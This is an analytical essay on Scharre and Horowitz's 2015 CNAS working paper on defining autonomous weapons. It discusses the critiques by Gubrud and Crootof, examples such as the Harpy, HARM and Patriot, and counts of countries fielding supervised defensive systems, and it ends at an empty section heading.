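# "An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems" (2015): Scharre and Horowitz's definitions and their use

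## Why the paper was written and what it means by autonomy

The term "autonomous weapon" usually means a weapon that picks out and attacks targets without a person choosing them. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) is a working paper in which Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz try to make that rough definition precise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it on 13 February 2015. Scharre was then a fellow at CNAS and director of its 20YY Warfare Initiative, a programme on future war. Horowitz was an associate professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania and held an adjunct post at CNAS.

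Scharre and Horowitz ask what autonomy is, how weapons use it today, and what an "autonomous weapon" is. They leave law and ethics for later because they think nobody can judge such weapons before knowing which weapons are meant. They start from the premise that autonomous weapons, however defined, "generally do not exist today", and infer that a definition that covers large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. Much of their argument depends on this premise, so anyone who thinks armies already field such weapons has grounds to object from the start.

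### The dispute over "killer robots"

On 19 November 2012, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic released *Losing Humanity*, a report subtitled "The Case Against Killer Robots". Two days later, the US Defense Department issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. It was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, pressed for a ban and had 54 member groups by the time the CNAS paper came out.

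From 13 to 16 May 2014, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva to discuss "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The CCW is a United Nations treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, called the meeting the first multilateral one on the subject, and UN Geneva (2014) reported record attendance. According to the CCW (2014) agenda, technical experts including Scharre were to address two basic questions on the first afternoon: how autonomy differs from automaticity, and what levels of autonomy there are.

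The meeting did not settle either. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, France and the United States thought it was too early to formulate a definition. This was a slightly odd position for the United States, which had been using its own definition for eighteen months. In a post on the website Just Security that July, Scharre described the talks as serious but marked by confusion about their subject. He noted that the phrase "autonomous robot" can call to mind a Roomba vacuum cleaner or the Terminator.

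By February 2015 Scharre and Horowitz were blunter, calling the lack of clarity on basic terms "a recipe for disaster". They objected that some people wanted to ban or regulate a category before anyone had agreed what it included, and that the campaigners had yet to offer a clear definition. The second objection is hard to reconcile with their own appendix, which reprints a definition from Human Rights Watch, the employer of the Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham. They could fairly say that the Human Rights Watch wording did not settle hard cases, such as a missile that finds its target with its own sensor.

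### Four definitions already in circulation

The appendix collects four earlier attempts at a definition. The one with legal force inside a military comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Human-supervised systems, whose operators can step in and stop an engagement, count as autonomous too. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive also defines "target selection" as the determination that a particular target or group is to be engaged.

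These labels determined how much approval a project needed. Three kinds of weapon could go through the ordinary process: semi-autonomous weapons; human-supervised weapons that defend a manned base or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, provided they do not select people as targets; and autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. For any other use, two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, these officials could request a waiver, but not of the legal review. The directive therefore did not forbid autonomous weapons, but it required every system to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

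In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch had sorted robotic weapons by the human's role in the decision, or "loop". With a human *in the loop*, the robot selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it does both under the supervision of someone who can override it. With a human *out of the loop*, it does both without human input.

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, used the same vocabulary in April 2013 but doubted that the middle position would hold in practice. He wrote that robots often decide in nanoseconds, using information that a supervisor may have no practical way to inspect. In those circumstances, he argued, the supervisor is in fact out of the loop. Heyns also pointed out that people still remain in a "wider loop", since they program the goals and decide whether to switch the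 machine on.

The fourth and shortest definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2014). For an expert meeting in March 2014, it defined autonomous weapon systems as "weapons that can independently select and attack targets". It explained this as autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

All four definitions describe a weapon that chooses and attacks a target without a human making that choice. None requires the weapon to be intelligent, and Heyns said that the word "autonomous" implies neither free will nor moral agency. The definitions are similar in wording, as Scharre and Horowitz say, but there is more disagreement behind them than the paper suggests. The Red Cross counts acquiring and tracking targets as critical functions, while the Pentagon lists both among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may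 perform. Human Rights Watch held that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but the Red Cross reported that weapons with significant autonomy in selecting and attacking targets were already in use.

Scharre had a stake in this comparison. He worked at the Pentagon from 2008 to 2013 and, as Waxman (2014) noted in *New CNAS Program on Autonomous Weapons*, led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09. In his Just Security post, he discloses that he helped shape the policy. The author note in the 2015 paper gives only his CNAS position, although the definitions he and Horowitz propose rework the directive's.

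### The Ethical Autonomy project

The paper was the first in a series from Ethical Autonomy, a project that CNAS (2014) had announced in late October 2014. Scharre, Horowitz and Ben FitzGerald, the head of CNAS's technology programme, were its co-directors. Its stated goal was to help states, activists, academics and militaries think through autonomy in future weapons. The MacArthur Foundation, a private foundation, funded the project. Its list of grants to the think tank, *Center for a New American Security*, shows $100,000 over two years, awarded in 2014. Waxman, a Columbia law professor who had served at the Pentagon, advised readers to watch the project closely because CNAS had strong links to the Defense Department.

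Four more papers followed. A primer on "meaningful human control" came out in March 2015, and *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015) followed in April as a briefing for CCW delegates. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) is about accidents. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an Army psychologist's account of automation in the Patriot air defence system. According to the first paper, the series was to end with a final report in late 2015. That report seems never to have been published. The 2016 and 2017 papers both list earlier papers in the series, and neither list includes it.

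The March primer bears most closely on the question of definitions. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, had coined "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British policy, and a year later the phrase was a major theme of the Geneva talks. Nobody had pinned it down. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked at how people control weapons now and arrived at three components:

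- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

The word "informed" is meant to exclude a case that Peter Asaro, a scholar who favours a ban, had described. In it, a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, firing a weapon each time without controlling anything that matters.

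Horowitz and Scharre also wanted to keep the standard from being too strict. In May 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on the issue, had asked that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a way to call off an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A standard that soldiers have almost never met cannot identify what is new about autonomy. This argument is sound as a point about definitions but weaker as a point about policy, since a campaigner may well want stricter rules for future machines than for older weapons.

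In the primer, Scharre and Horowitz count human-supervised defensive systems among the weapons that people meaningfully control today. But their real example of an "accountability gap", in which a weapon hits the wrong target and no human is held responsible, involves one of these systems, the US Patriot, whose batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

### Three dimensions of autonomy

Scharre and Horowitz first define autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Air bags and anti-lock brakes both have it. They argue that the confusion arises because people use the word for three different properties and switch between them.

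One is **the human's relation to the machine**, described with the same loop terms but generalized to any device. A semi-autonomous machine (human in the loop) performs an action, then waits for a person before continuing. A human-supervised machine (on the loop) carries on by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A fully autonomous machine (out of the loop) carries on by itself and nobody can intervene. These categories do not depend on how intelligent the machine is. As Scharre remarked in 2016, a household thermostat runs fully autonomously whenever the owner is out, and the owner finds out how it did after coming home.

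**The machine's complexity** is a separate matter. People tend to say "automatic" for simple mechanical responses, as in a toaster or a trip wire, and "automated" for rule-based systems such as a programmable thermostat. Some keep "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves, so that nobody can predict their behaviour by reading the code. Scharre and Horowitz find no clear boundaries between these grades. Delegates in Geneva asked how autonomy differs from automaticity, and other sources answer the question differently. Heyns said that automatic systems work in structured surroundings and autonomous ones in open surroundings. A speaker at the Red Cross meeting said that automatic systems reason by fixed rules and autonomous ones by probabilities.

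Last comes **the task**. Here the authors compare a toaster with a land mine. Both work by a very simple mechanical switch, so they match in complexity. Both run with the human out of the loop once someone has set them, so they match in their relation to people as well. With those two properties held equal, all that separates a kitchen appliance from a lethal weapon is the job it does. It is therefore meaningless, Scharre and Horowitz write, to call a machine autonomous without naming the function. (Directive 3000.09, as it happens, exempts mines altogether.)

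Scharre later built this into an account of risk. A system's "damage potential" is the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on the task and the setting, which determine how bad a mistake can be, and on the type of human control, which affects how long the mistake continues. A self-driving car is more dangerous than a toaster, and more dangerous among pedestrians than on a closed track.

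Scharre had published the scheme, including the toaster and mine examples, in July 2014, seven months before the February 2015 paper. A speaker at the Red Cross meeting in March 2014 had named the same three considerations, but the record does not identify the speaker because the meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule. The paper's main addition is to use the scheme to argue against ranking weapons by "levels" of autonomy.

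Such rankings were common, but Scharre and Horowitz observe that they rarely matched one another. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had given up on levels in 2012. The three dimensions help explain why. A mine ranks at the bottom for complexity and at the top for freedom from human control. The reverse is true of a sophisticated computer that sifts radar signals and then waits for an officer's approval, so no single scale can sensibly rank both. This also means that a weapon can get much smarter without people handing any decisions over to it.

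The scheme is a little less tidy than the paper suggests. Tasks do not line up along a scale the way degrees of supervision do, though the paper calls all three dimensions "spectrums". The dimensions are independent by definition, as the paper says, but in practice one can weaken another. The supervisor Heyns describes loses control because the machine is too fast and too opaque, and Scharre warned in 2016 that operators may find a weapon's failures harder to predict as it grows more complex.

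The scheme makes the vague question of whether a machine is autonomous easier to answer by asking which tasks it performs autonomously. A self-driving car, for example, drives itself, but the passenger chooses the destination. For weapons, the tasks include finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, aiming, deciding which to attack and in what order, timing the shot, homing in and detonating. The four earlier definitions all singled out the selection and attack of targets, and Scharre had written in 2014 that this was "precisely the right place to focus attention".

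## How the paper decides whether a weapon is autonomous

Scharre and Horowitz classify a weapon by what a human has decided about its targets. They give three definitions:

- An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, is "intended to select and engage targets" that no human has specifically decided to attack.
- A *human-supervised autonomous weapon system* has the same characteristics, but its operators can monitor how it performs and step in to halt it.
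- A *semi-autonomous weapon* automates at least one targeting function and, once activated, is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human has decided to attack.

Anyone who wants to classify a real weapon can turn these definitions into two steps:

1. Ask whether a human has decided to attack this individual target or this specific group of targets. If so, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If not, it is autonomous.
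2. If the weapon is autonomous, ask whether a human can monitor and halt it. If so, it is human-supervised. If not, it is fully autonomous.

The order matters because the two steps are easy to confuse. Many missiles are "fire and forget", meaning that nobody can recall them after launch, but that alone does not make them autonomous. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, mentions torpedoes "that become autonomous when the operator cuts the wire". By Scharre and Horowitz's test, cutting the wire ends the operator's control but does not change who chose the target. If the crew fired the torpedo at a ship they had picked, it is still semi-autonomous.

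Scharre and Horowitz count human-supervised weapons as autonomous because the supervisor does not choose the target. A missile defence system that fires on its own while an officer watches is therefore autonomous. The 2012 directive required that operators be able to stop a supervised weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but Scharre and Horowitz leave that condition out. They admit that a supervisor may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement and able only to shut the system down afterwards.

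In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) objected that a system with a working off switch meets Scharre and Horowitz's definition even if nobody is watching it. Crootof treats supervision as part of how an army uses a weapon, with no bearing on whether the weapon is autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz could accept most of this, since they count supervised weapons as autonomous.

Scharre and Horowitz classify the whole weapon system, which includes the munition, the platform that launches it, the sensors, the communications links and the process by which people choose targets. A missile's seeker, the sensor that finds and homes in on a target, is not enough to determine whether the weapon is autonomous, because the classification also depends on the doctrine and procedures for its use.

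### Capability and intention

The 2012 directive defined autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what they are intended to do. The same missile could easily meet both definitions. It might be able to find a target unaided, while its users intend it to hit only the ship they have picked.

Scharre and Horowitz put "intended" into both definitions, which removes the overlap. They also spell out that the human must have decided on the specific targets, because some critics had counted a seeker's search as a kind of selecting. They reserve the word "decision" for people, so that a missile can be classified without settling whether machines have free will. Crootof thought the new wording improved on the directive by clarifying the role of the human decision and the need for the chosen target to be specific.

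However, the change makes it harder to check whether a weapon is autonomous. An engineer can test a weapon's capabilities on a range, but evidence of how its users intend to use it comes from manuals, training and the users themselves.

Crootof instead strengthened the directive's "can" to "is capable of". Under this definition, a weapon system is autonomous if it is "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets", based on conclusions from the information it gathers and on constraints programmed in advance. Crootof compares it to a Roomba, which is an autonomous vacuum cleaner even if its owner only ever points it at dirty spots and never lets it work out how to clean the whole room. Similarly, a naval gun that can choose its own targets is autonomous even if its crew always keep it in a mode where they choose.

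### Two weapons that attack radars

Scharre and Horowitz's most useful example, given in a footnote, is the pairing of the Israeli Harpy and the American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile), which both home in on enemy radars and destroy them. Scharre wrote in 2014 that the seekers in a Harpy and a homing missile of this type may work the same way.

The Harpy and the HARM differ in how long they can stay in the air. The Harpy has a maximum range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, so it can fly for at least 500 ÷ 185 ≈ 2.7 hours. The HARM has a maximum range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres per hour, so it can fly for 90 ÷ 1,200 = 0.075 hours, or about four and a half minutes.

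The HARM is semi-autonomous because its user has to know which radar to attack. It flies for only four and a half minutes, which is too short to search a wide area, so a pilot who fires one with no particular radar in mind will most likely waste it. The Harpy can fly a search pattern over a wide area for 2.7 hours, and the person who launches it knows only that it will attack radars that fit its programmed criteria. Nobody supervises it either, so it is fully autonomous.

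The example is persuasive partly because the Harpy can fly about 36 times as long as the HARM. Scharre and Horowitz set no threshold between the two, so a missile that could search for twenty minutes would be hard to classify by flight time alone. But their test is whether a person chose the target, and flight time is only evidence of how people have to use a weapon.

### Torpedoes, missiles and mines

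The HARM is a guided munition, a weapon that corrects its course after launch. Some guided munitions fly to a place, such as GPS coordinates or a spot that someone marks with a laser. These are easy to classify, because whoever enters the coordinates or points the laser has chosen what to hit. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons* argues that autonomous weapons are more than "smarter smart bombs" because a precision bomb is merely good at finding a particular location. The hard cases are among munitions that home in on the target itself, which this argument does not cover.

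Scharre and Horowitz begin with the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which they call the first guided munition. It ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two hydrophones, which picked up the noise of a ship's propeller and steered the torpedo towards it. The Wren is semi-autonomous because the submarine crew found a ship and aimed at it before firing, and the hydrophones only corrected the aim.

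An air-to-air missile that locks on after launch is harder to classify. In a fight beyond visual range, the pilot has no image of the enemy aircraft and relies on what a computer infers from radar, along with altitude, airspeed, "friend or foe" signals and a general sense of the situation. The pilot decides to attack and fires. The missile carries no data about that particular aircraft. It flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that meets its parameters. Scharre and Horowitz still classify it as semi-autonomous because the pilot chooses the target and follows tactics and procedures meant to ensure that only the intended aircraft are in view when the seeker comes on.

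An aircraft releases the American sensor fuzed weapon over enemy tanks, and the weapon scatters small submunitions, or "skeets", with infrared sensors. When a skeet detects a hot vehicle below, it fires a shaped charge at it. The pilot does not know which skeet will hit which tank but has chosen the group of tanks to attack, so the weapon is semi-autonomous.

In 2014 Scharre conceded that if a pilot launched this weapon without knowing of specific vehicles, it would be selecting its own targets. In the 2015 paper he and Horowitz say instead that such a launch would be useless, because the weapon cannot search an area of several kilometres. Both remarks can be true, but the earlier one is more revealing because it makes the bomb's class depend on what the pilot knows.

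Mines fit the scheme badly. Nobody decides which soldier or ship will set off a mine, and usually nobody can monitor and halt it once it is in place, so by the two steps above it looks fully autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz avoid this result by observing that people generally leave mines out of the discussion. Their reasons are that a mine is simple and therefore predictable, that it cannot move, and that whoever laid it knows where it is, or at least which area is mined. These are sensible reasons for treating mines separately, but none of them appears in the definition. Simplicity is an especially awkward reason because the paper treats a machine's complexity as independent of its relation to human control.

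Scharre and Horowitz say that an encapsulated torpedo mine selects targets, although a passing ship triggers it just as it would an ordinary mine. Being set off by a ship therefore does not show that an ordinary mine "selects" nothing. The encapsulated torpedo mine is a sea mine that opens a capsule and releases a torpedo, which then tracks a nearby target. Scharre and Horowitz consider it closer to the Harpy than to an ordinary mine, and they class the PMK-2, a mine of this type in Russian and Chinese service, as fully autonomous. The Cove's article classes an American equivalent, the Captor, which entered service in 1979, the same way. These weapons differ from an ordinary mine in their freedom of movement, which the definition does not mention either.

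Crootof at least excludes ordinary mines openly. Her definition requires an autonomous weapon to act on "conclusions derived from gathered information", which leaves out a mine that only reacts to pressure. But a mine would count as autonomous if it processed that pressure to work out whether it came from a child or a tank. Crootof admits that critics could call this line arbitrary "with some justification".

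### Do homing missiles already select targets?

Mark Gubrud, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thought that Scharre and Horowitz drew the line between autonomous weapons and others in the wrong place. Crootof quotes a May 2014 post in which Gubrud complained that the directive exempted homing munitions however sophisticated their sensors and computers became, and called this "a loophole The Terminator could walk through". In December 2014 he wrote another post, *Killer Robots and Laser-Guided Bombs*, in reply to an article by Scharre and Horowitz. Their 2015 paper cites that post and a draft of Crootof's article in a footnote on people who think that a homing munition selects its own target.

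Scharre and Horowitz reply in the same footnote that if a seeker makes a weapon autonomous, then autonomous weapons have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing". They add that a munition used against a target that a person has chosen differs significantly from a weapon that searches a wide area for its own targets.

Gubrud (2015) responded two months after the paper came out, writing that the fuss "is not about the past, it is about the future". His main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, then about to enter production in the United States. It can steer around unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, identify the ship it is to attack and plan its final approach, all without human contact. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud granted that a human may have named the target beforehand, but argued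 that if this makes the missile semi-autonomous, the Terminator is semi-autonomous too, as long as it takes its orders from a person.

Gubrud also objected to reserving the word "decision" for humans. A missile approaching an unknown ship compares radar and infrared signals with a database, scores how well they match, and attacks if the score passes a threshold. The designers can set the threshold high, but if they required certainty, the missile would never attack. Weather, countermeasures, software faults and deception can affect the result. The "specific target" that a distant human chose is only an idea, and the missile has to determine whether the object in front of it matches that idea.

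Gubrud proposed a simpler rule, under which any system that operates without further human intervention is autonomous. If it does what its users wanted, "it just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". This rule covers many existing missiles, but he did not want to ban them all. A treaty could list permitted exceptions, such as missiles that fly to fixed coordinates, and allow automatic defences under restrictions.

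The "fuss for nothing" reply is weak against either critic, because calling homing munitions autonomous could be correct even if it is inconvenient for people who think autonomous weapons are new. Gubrud can accept that such weapons are old and still want rules for the next generation. Crootof does accept it, and argues that because autonomous weapons are already in lawful use, they cannot be unlawful as a class.

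The second half of the footnote is much better. The crew that fired a Wren knew which ship they meant to sink, whereas the person who launches a Harpy does not know which radar it will destroy. Gubrud's rule does not account for this difference, which bears on whether anyone has considered the particular attack.

The anti-ship missile is a harder case than the Wren. Scharre and Horowitz say that a weapon can avoid threats, change its route and recognise targets while remaining semi-autonomous, provided that it attacks only what a person has chosen. They are confident that existing lock-on-after-launch weapons meet this condition because the seeker has a narrow view and little time. A missile that searches for a fleet has neither limit. It must recognise the right ship itself to carry out the person's choice, and Gubrud expects errors in that recognition. Scharre and Horowitz's two definitions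 do not distinguish between relying on a limited seeker and relying on the missile's ability to recognise its target, although the second is clearly riskier.

### Whose intention, and how large a group?

In *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, Markoff (2014) described a 2013 test of an experimental missile off Southern California. A B-1 bomber launched the missile, and the pilots directed it for the first half of its flight. It then broke off communication, picked one of three ships, a 260-foot unmanned freighter, and struck it.

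This missile's classification depends on what the people behind the test had decided, which an observer could not have told from its flight. It was semi-autonomous if they had chosen the freighter and the missile had to distinguish it from the other ships, or if they had chosen all three ships as a group and did not mind which one it hit. It was autonomous if they had set it to attack any ship that met a description.

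The British Brimstone missile is a real weapon that raises the same difficulty. It was designed to attack massed Soviet tanks, according to the trade publisher UST Media. Its radar scans the vehicles below, and its computer compares them with stored signatures and selects the one with the highest priority. Crews could fire it in the general direction of the enemy and rely on it to find tanks, which sounds much like an autonomous weapon.

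However, UST Media also reports that over Syria and Iraq, the Royal Air Force's rules of engagement required crews to identify the target visually and lock on before launch, which made the missile semi-autonomous in use. Crootof could not establish whether operators program the missile to seek a specific target or a type of target, but says it is autonomous if they program it to seek a type. Crootof classifies weapons by capability, so changing the rules of engagement would not change the classification.

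Scharre and Horowitz can handle Brimstone by classifying each use separately, but their definition depends on how a weapon system "is intended" to behave, and they do not say by whom. Brimstone's designers and the pilots over Syria had different intentions. Intention is probably the right thing for a commander to consider when deciding what to launch, but it is a poor basis for a treaty, because a foreign inspector could not learn much about it by opening up the missile and rules of engagement can change overnight.

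The phrase "specific group" is just as loose, because Scharre and Horowitz set no limit on how many targets a group may contain or how far apart they may be. On 16 September 2011, according to Gulf News' *'Smart bombs' that can pick whom to kill*, British aircraft fired two dozen Brimstones at a group of Libyan tanks. That group seems specific enough, but a commander could also call every radar in a province a group.

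Their examples suggest a way to stop this. The pilot who drops a sensor fuzed weapon knows of these particular vehicles and where they are, while the person who launches a Harpy has only a description. By that standard, a group would be specific if the human knows of its members beforehand, and "every radar in the province" would not qualify unless someone had located them. The rule is reasonable, but the reader has to infer it, and it leaves odd cases. If intelligence officers had located five radars in a valley and a commander sent five Harpies to destroy them, the Harpies would arguably be semi-autonomous for that attack.

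The definitions also contain little about how good the human decision has to be. Crootof discusses Israel's Iron Dome, which identifies an incoming rocket and recommends a response, leaving an operator seconds to approve it. The operator makes the decision, so by the two steps Iron Dome is semi-autonomous in this mode. Crootof counts it as effectively autonomous, arguing that an operator needs enough time to weigh the nature of the target, its military significance and the likely incidental harm. In their March 2015 primer, Scharre and Horowitz required an informed and conscious decision for "meaningful human control", but they never added that requirement to their definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

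Near the end of the paper, Scharre and Horowitz suggest dropping the word "autonomous" and calling autonomous weapons "self-targeted weapons" and semi-autonomous ones "human-targeted weapons". The new names would stop people from arguing about intelligence and free will, and a missile would not sound more autonomous just because it was cleverer. But "self-targeted" could be misread as describing a weapon aimed at itself. The names also would not have ended the argument over the anti-ship missile, since Gubrud could have called it self-targeted and the Pentagon could have called it human-targeted.

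## The survey of weapons in service

Scharre and Horowitz looked for existing weapons that met their definition of human-supervised autonomous weapon systems. They used public sources, mostly manufacturers' web pages, trade magazines and US government notices. In Appendix B they list 16 "selected examples", with the maker, year of introduction and operating countries for each. From these entries they conclude that at least 30 countries have such systems.

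Six of the 16 defend against aircraft and missiles. Aegis, Goalkeeper, Kashtan, Phalanx and SeaRAM protect ships, and Patriot is a land-based missile system. The other ten are active protection systems, which sit on armoured vehicles and shoot down incoming rockets and missiles. They include the Israeli Trophy and the Russian Arena. Three of the ten (the American Iron Curtain and Quick Kill, and the South African LEDS-150) were still unfinished when the paper came out.

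### How a supervised defence engages a missile

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for SIPRI, describe how these defences work. The Phalanx, a gun that is a ship's last line of defence, goes through four steps:

1. Its radar sends out radio signals and picks up their reflection from an object in the air.
2. Its computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed falls between two preset limits.
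3. If several objects pass these checks, the computer ranks them and takes the most imminent threat first.
4. The gun then either waits for an operator's approval or, in automatic mode, fires while an operator watches and can abort.

The computer treats anything that flies towards the ship at the right speed as a threat, without identifying it. Larger missile defences often add a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but this can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly, since one that doesn't answer may be an enemy or an airliner. Close-in guns usually lack this query. To reduce the risk of firing on civilian or friendly military aircraft, crews generally load the flight paths of those aircraft into their systems.

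Active protection systems work in much the same way but have far less time to react. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, a system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. One that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from ten metres. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. Waiting for a person's approval would therefore nearly double the slower system's reaction time, even if that person spent no time judging whether the threat was real.

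Scharre and Horowitz's reason for all supervised systems is that it would be "physically impossible" for people to approve each engagement and still defend effectively. That is plainly true of active protection systems, but less so of the larger air defences. The British Rapier takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, which is long enough for someone to approve or reject an attack on a single aircraft. The difficulty with these larger systems is often the number of targets. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, explains that the operator of a close-in gun normally picks the targets and switches to automatic mode when there are too many to handle.

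The same gun is therefore semi-autonomous in one mode and autonomous in the other. Scharre and Horowitz count a country if it has a system with an automatic mode, even if its crews never use that mode. This way of counting is closer to Crootof's test of capability than to their own test of intention.

### The limits on their use, and how they fail

Scharre and Horowitz found that armed forces had used these systems narrowly. The systems defended bases and vehicles with people in them, and targeted objects rather than people. Their operators supervised them in real time and were close enough to disable them by hand after a malfunction or cyber attack.

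The second limit excludes only weapons that search for human beings as such. The "objects" still include aircraft, which usually have people inside, and the Phalanx can also fire at small attack boats.

The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun made by Samsung and designed to shoot people, may be an exception to that limit. In a footnote, Scharre and Horowitz report that some sources say it has a supervised automatic mode, while others say that a person must authorise each shot. They leave the question open, yet write in their conclusion, without qualification, that supervised systems do not target people.

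Boulanin and Verbruggen agree with the second account. They write that the gun could only alert an operator, who then took control, and that running it took at least two people. South Korea never put it in the Demilitarized Zone, where the 1953 armistice forbids such weapons, and had retired it by 2017.

They also describe a harder case that Scharre and Horowitz do not mention, the Super aEgis II, a gun completed in 2010 by the South Korean company DODAAM. DODAAM designed it to find, warn and shoot people by itself. It can detect a person three kilometres away in daylight, but it recognises people chiefly by heat and movement and cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. According to the company, every customer uses that mode. The gun is therefore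 semi-autonomous in practice, but it would count as autonomous if classified by its available modes, as Scharre and Horowitz classify air defences.

The remaining safeguard is the supervisor, but Scharre and Horowitz concede that the supervisor may only be able to stop the system after a wrong engagement. That may be good enough if a gun has fired at a flock of birds, but it helps little if the first mistake is to shoot down an aircraft with a crew, as Patriot batteries did in 2003.

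Supervisors can also cause the error. On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Boulanin and Verbruggen recount that the ship's Aegis system correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, believed that it was a combat aircraft descending towards them. The crew themselves decided to fire, so an approval step would not have saved the airliner. Heyns warned that supervision may be nominal because machines are too fast, but the Vincennes crew erred even though they had the information they needed.

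### Checking the figure of 30 countries

Scharre and Horowitz write in the introduction that at least 30 countries "have" supervised defences, and elsewhere that these countries "use" or "operate" them. But they introduce their list of countries as those that "employ or have in development" at least one system, which is a looser standard.

The list does contain 30 names. Operators of the six air and missile defences in Appendix B account for 28 of them. France is on the list because of Shark, an active protection system. South Africa appears to qualify only through the LEDS-150, which Saab expected to introduce in 2015. The appendix names no operator for it, only reported interest from India and Pakistan. On this evidence, 29 countries had a supervised system and South Africa was developing one.

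This hardly matters, because the true number was almost certainly higher. The Phalanx entry refers to 25 navies but names only 16, and some of the other nine may belong to countries missing from the list. Another entry mentions an unnamed Asian buyer, rumoured to be Singapore, which is not on the list.

The paper also contains two apparent slips about particular weapons, neither of which affects the count. Scharre and Horowitz give Goalkeeper as an example of a system that defends land bases, although it is best known as a ship's gun. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that close-in weapons of this type can protect a ship or a base, so the description may not be strictly wrong, but the Centurion, which they identify as land-based, would have been a better example. The appendix dates Patriot to 2002, whereas the SIPRI study gives 1984, though the later date may be that of an upgraded version.

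### SIPRI's larger survey

Two years later, Boulanin and Verbruggen published a much broader survey. They recorded 381 military systems with some autonomous function, 175 of them armed, in use or under development in twelve major arms-producing countries. They drew on industry guides, press reports, interviews and YouTube videos, tried to find three independent sources for each system, and graded the reliability of their information. They do not claim that the survey is complete, and they left out guided munitions because covering them would have required a separate study.

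Of the 381 systems, 154 used autonomy for some part of targeting. These divide as follows:

- 50 help a human operator, who decides whether to attack.
- 31 help an operator and may or may not be able to attack by themselves.
- 49 can attack without an operator's direct involvement.
- 24 are surveillance systems, almost all of them unarmed, that pass on information about targets.

The 49 are mainly defences against incoming projectiles, which supports Scharre and Horowitz's picture of what such weapons are for. The numbers are larger in every category, however:

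| | Scharre and Horowitz, 2015 | Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with automatic air defences | 28 | at least 89 |
| Models of active protection system | 10 | 17 |
| Models of sentry gun | 1, disputed | 3 |
| Loitering munitions in service that can choose their own targets | 1 | 4 |

The figures in the first row are not quite comparable, because SIPRI's map of these countries includes "semi-automatic" systems, some of which may always need a person's approval. Still, 30 was low, since Boulanin and Verbruggen list 35 users for one weapon alone, the Skyguard, a Swiss air defence system with autonomous engagement that dates from 1985 and does not appear in Appendix B.

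For active protection systems, the longer list shows how few were in real use. Only seven of the 17 models were in service. Developers had finished another six that no army ever acquired. The SIPRI tables also show no users for Trench Coat, which Scharre and Horowitz list as operated by Israel, and mark the information on France's Shark as conflicting. (France makes several air defence systems of its own, so its place among the 30 is safe.)

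The larger count weakens the 2015 paper's premise that autonomous weapons generally do not exist yet, because the paper's definition includes supervised defences. In a footnote, Scharre and Horowitz call these systems a "notable exception", used under tight restrictions. Calling them an exception was already questionable with 30 countries, and it is harder to accept if the number is close to 89.

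### Weapons with no human on the loop

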